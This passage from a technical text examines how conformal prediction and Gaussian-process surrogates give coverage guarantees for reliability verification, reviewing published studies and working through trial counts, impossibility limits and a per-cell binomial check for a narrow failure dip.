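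3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (K + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. At a new condition x, report the interval μ(x) ± qσ(x).

The proof requires the calibration observations and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Ignoring ties, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores, so it is no larger than q with probability k/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds even if the kernel is wrong.

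With 99 calibration observations and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. If q is 3.1, the engineers replace the GP's usual multiplier of 1.96 with 3.1, which makes every interval 1.6 times as wide. With fewer than 19 calibration observations, k is larger than K, and only an infinite interval has a 95% guarantee.

A single multiplier handles the dip badly. Suppose the engineers observe f exactly, and the surrogate uses the Matérn-5/2 kernel with known values at 0.60 and 0.64. Its standard deviation in the dip is at most 0.041, while f falls by 4.3, so the score at the bottom is over 100. Only 2% of random calibration conditions land in the dip, so the 95% multiplier doesn't need to cover them. A 99% multiplier has to cover about half of them, so it must be roughly 70 or more. Every interval would then be at least 27 times as wide as the GP's own 99% interval, even where the surrogate was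 accurate.

### Coverage in experiments

When engineers have few trials, splitting the data can leave too little for fitting or calibration. In *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024) adapted jackknife+, which uses every observation for both. They leave out each observation in turn, fit a GP to the rest, and scale the residual at the omitted point by a power of the GP's standard deviation. They then build the interval from all of these GPs' predictions and the scaled residuals. A nominal 95% interval is guaranteed only 90% coverage. A more cautious "min-max" version, which uses the lowest and highest of the predictions, restores the 95% guarantee.

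The table gives results for nominal 95% intervals with a Matérn-5/2 kernel and residuals scaled by the square root of the standard deviation. Each cell shows the coverage on held-out data, then the average width.

| Data | Observations | GP credible interval | Scaled jackknife+ | Scaled min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer performance, 7 inputs | 209 | 97.6%, 84.5 | 95.2%, 49.0 | 95.2%, 66.5 |
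| Noisy test function, 10 inputs | 600 | 91.7%, 0.139 | 96.7%, 0.177 | 96.7%, 0.208 |
| Clogging of steam generators, 7 inputs | 1,000 | 88.5%, 1.94 | 91.0%, 1.77 | 95.5%, 2.18 |

The last row is the most informative. It comes from a simulator that the French utility EDF uses for nuclear plants, with 200 runs held out for testing. The jackknife+ intervals were narrower than the GP's and still contained more of the true values. The first row has only 42 test cases, too few to distinguish 95% from 98%. On the clogging data, interval width was a weak guide to error, with a rank correlation of 0.28 for both the GP and jackknife+ intervals.

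Pion and Vazquez ran a larger comparison, with 20 exact observations per input variable, 4,000 test points and 100 repetitions. On the Goldstein–Price function, which has two inputs, nominal 95% GP intervals contained the true value at 88% of points, and the jackknife+ intervals of Jaber and colleagues contained it at 93%. On the Branin function, the GP intervals contained it at 100% of points and the jackknife+ intervals at 95%, but the jackknife+ intervals were 58% as wide. Conformal calibration can therefore correct intervals that are too narrow or too wide.

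Coverage was 93% instead of 95% partly because Pion and Vazquez fitted the kernel parameters to the same observations they used for calibration, which breaks exchangeability. When they took the parameters from a separate data set, one of their conformal methods reached its nominal coverage on average. The difference nearly disappeared beyond about 20 observations per input.

They also propose a method that has no guarantee. It keeps the GP's mean and fits a bell curve with adjustable tails to the leave-one-out residuals. At the most cautious setting, its nominal 95% intervals had 95% to 99% coverage on the six functions, but they were 1.4 to 5.4 times as wide as the GP's.

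### Declaring whole regions safe

*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses conformal intervals to sort regions of operating conditions into safe and unsafe. Its simulators are deterministic once the conditions are fixed. Each run returns a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and larger if it does so by a wider margin.

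One method runs the simulator at random conditions within a region, fits a surrogate to half of the results, and uses the other half to find a conformal half-width d. If the surrogate's lowest prediction minus d is positive, the method labels the region safe. If the surrogate's highest prediction plus d is negative, the method labels the region unsafe. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats these steps until the pieces reach a minimum size.

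The experiments used a 95% level, with 100 runs per region for the vehicles and 10 for the glucose model. The table shows the share of the space in each class.

| System | Conditions varied | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered car climbing a hill | 2 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Lane keeping by a neural network | 2 | 77.2% | 22.0% | 0.8% |
| F-16 in level flight | 2 | 67.2% | 32.8% | 0% |
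| F-16 pulling up | 2 | 43.5% | 56.1% | 0.4% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 2 | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |
| Blood glucose with five meals a day | 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Fan and colleagues compared these maps with denser simulations but did not measure coverage. Most maps matched well. In the ground-avoidance case, the safe and unsafe conditions were so intermixed that the method marked too much as unsafe. The method also needs many runs. The car's map has 364 regions and required at least 36,400 runs for two conditions.

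In the glucose test, the method classified the whole ten-dimensional space as safe, but 6.6% of it was unsafe according to the denser simulations. Splitting ten runs in half leaves five calibration scores, and the formula requires the sixth smallest, which doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues write that the method can give the required guarantee with any number of samples, but with so few runs the only interval with a 95% guarantee is infinite.

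Selecting the regions that look safe causes another problem, even with 100 runs. Suppose a surrogate misses failures in a tenth of a region. With 50 calibration runs, the engineers use the 49th smallest score, so they overlook the failures if at most one run hits them, which happens 3.4% of the time. The conformal guarantee still holds on average over all campaigns, but every such region they accept has a failure rate of 10%, twice the permitted 5%.

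Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, extend this work with a comparison to value-at-risk, here a robustness level that runs exceed with a chosen probability. They estimate it from a percentile of the sampled runs, without the small-sample correction built into conformal prediction. They also describe the binomial distribution of pass-or-fail results as an assumption of rival methods, but it follows from drawing runs independently and at random from one region. Counting failures among such draws therefore needs no more assumptions than their method does.

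### Outcomes are not probabilities

In these studies, the conformal interval covers a number that engineers can observe, but they can't observe p(x), only passes and failures. A conformal method for pass-or-fail outcomes returns a set containing pass, fail or both. For the detector in the running example, "pass" is correct 96.3% of the time, so a method with 95% coverage can return "pass" alone everywhere, including at x = 0.62. The method would give the same answer for a detector with p = 0.96 as for one with p = 0.9999.

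In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) criticise three 2024 papers on control systems and robots for treating conformal prediction sets as bounds on a failure rate. The papers use a version of conformal prediction that, with high confidence over the calibration data, returns a set with a chosen coverage. If the failure rate is too high, the method can achieve that coverage only by returning "pass or fail" often enough, which is always correct but tells engineers nothing. Coppola and Mazo recommend using ordinary binomial intervals instead, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval.

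Their advice is sound, although the two approaches can lead to the same decision. Suppose engineers fix the levels in advance, use 299 calibration trials and return "pass" only if none fails. If they treat "pass or fail" as inconclusive, they have carried out the 299-trial test. The theorem requires the levels to be chosen before seeing the data, but Coppola and Mazo found that in one of the papers they were chosen afterwards.

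### Two limits on assumption-free intervals

Barber (2020) proved that intervals for p(x) itself cannot become arbitrarily narrow without assumptions. Consider a method whose intervals C satisfy

P( p(X) ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

for every possible distribution of conditions and outcomes. Here X is a fresh condition, and the probability also averages over the n trials used to build the intervals. If no single condition has a positive probability, as when conditions vary continuously, the expected width of C(X) is at least a constant that does not depend on n. The constant depends on α and the distribution of p(X), and it is above zero whenever p(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1 at more than a fraction α of conditions.

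An example shows why. Suppose p(x) = 0.97 everywhere and α = 0.05.

1. Choose any z between 0.4 and 0.97. Imagine a second detector whose success probability is z at a share 0.03/(1 − z) of conditions, finely scattered at random, and 1 at all others. Its average is also 0.97.
2. If the engineers never test the same condition twice, they cannot distinguish the two detectors from their results.
3. The intervals must be valid for the second detector, so they can miss z at most (1 − z)/0.6 of the time.
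4. They must therefore contain z with probability at least 1 − (1 − z)/0.6. Integrating this over z from 0.4 to 0.97 gives an expected width of at least 0.27.

The width is at least 0.27 whether we run a hundred trials or a million. A GP can give a narrower interval only because its kernel rules out the second detector. Honest bands depend on a smoothness assumption for the same reason.

Barber's guarantee is only an average over conditions. Guaranteeing coverage at each condition separately is harder still, even for an observable score. As in the argument about honest bands, a change in a tiny neighbourhood of x hardly alters the data. If the score there could be any value v between 0 and 1, the interval at x must contain each v about 95% of the time, so its expected width is at least about 0.95. Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved a similar result for unbounded scores, which require infinite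 intervals.

### Guarantees that remain possible

Engineers can get coverage within groups of conditions that they choose in advance, such as day and night, by calibrating each group separately. The conformal proof then applies within each group, though coverage is still an average over that group. At the 95% level, each group needs at least 19 calibration observations, so 20 groups need at least 380.

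Engineers can also use the importance-sampling weights r(x)/q(x) to correct the calibration scores when they draw conditions independently from a density q(x) that differs from the service density r(x). Suppose service conditions are uniform but 80% of the calibration trials fall in one tenth of the range. Each of the remaining trials gets a weight of 4.5, and 400 trials have an effective sample size of only about 98. Pion and Vazquez suggest such weights for checking calibration during active sampling. But a rule such as Straddle always picks the condition with the best score, so there is no density q(x) to divide by. It is simpler to set aside some trials at random conditions and use only those for calibration.

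The simulator may also differ from the real world. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) combines a surrogate with a robust form of conformal inference for this case. For example, if no event's probability differs by more than 0.03 between the simulator and service, calibrating to 98% coverage in the simulator gives at least 95% coverage in service. Engineers have to justify the 0.03 with evidence from outside the simulator.

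Online conformal methods do without exchangeability by adjusting the intervals after each result. Gibbs and Candès (2021) update the permitted error rate by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. Misses make later intervals wider. With α = 0.05, a starting rate of 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the share of misses over 500 trials is certain to lie within 0.04 of 5%, however the engineers choose the conditions. This guarantee covers only the sequence of trials they ran. If active sampling never visits the dip, the method never has to cover it.

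Repeated trials at each condition remove the obstacle in Barber's theorem, because they can distinguish a detector with p = 0.97 everywhere from a mixture of better and worse conditions. Suppose engineers run 300 trials at each of 50 random conditions and compute a 98% binomial interval for p at each one. The conformal score is the largest distance from the surrogate's estimate to any point in that interval. Calibrating these scores at 97% gives intervals that contain p(X) with probability at least 95%, since the error rates of 2% and 3% add up to 5%. Even with a perfect surrogate, these 15,000 trials would give a half-width of roughly 0.05 for p near 0.97. The guarantee is also an average over conditions, so the intervals at conditions inside the dip could all fail to contain p.

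### A binomial check in each cell

Counting failures separately in each part of the range gives more protection against the dip. Suppose the engineers divide the range into 20 cells of width 0.05 before testing and run independent trials at random conditions in each cell. They accept a cell only if they can show that its average success probability is at least 0.95.

Testing each cell at 95% confidence would be too lenient, as with separate intervals at many conditions. The engineers instead divide the permitted 5% error equally among the 20 cells, as in the earlier plan with 20 test points, so each cell is allowed 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This Bonferroni correction limits the chance of accepting at least one cell with an average below 0.95 to 5%, wherever those cells are.

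If no failures are allowed, each cell now needs 117 trials instead of 59, since 0.95¹¹⁷ is just under 0.0025. That makes 2,340 trials in total. But a cell where p(x) is 0.97 throughout has only a 3% chance of passing all 117 trials. With 1,500 trials per cell, or 30,000 in total, the engineers can allow up to 51 failures in each cell and would accept such a cell 84% of the time. They would accept about 16 of the 19 good cells.

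The dip lies entirely in the cell from 0.60 to 0.65, where it lowers the average success probability to 0.836. The engineers should expect about 246 failures in 1,500 trials there, far above the limit of 51. Even the 117-trial test would almost certainly reject this cell. Cell width matters because the average over a cell wider than about a third of the range would stay above 0.95 despite the dip.

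A cell with a high average can still contain a narrow region of failure. For example, a cell 0.05 wide can have a triangular dip 0.002 wide where p(x) reaches zero, and its average will still be 0.95 if p(x) is 0.97 everywhere else. To rule that out, the engineers need smaller cells or a limit on how steeply p(x) can change.

The check needs many more trials as the number of operating conditions grows. Six conditions with five slices each give 15,625 cells. The correction only raises the number of failure-free trials needed per cell from 117 to 247, but the whole campaign then takes about 3.9 million trials.
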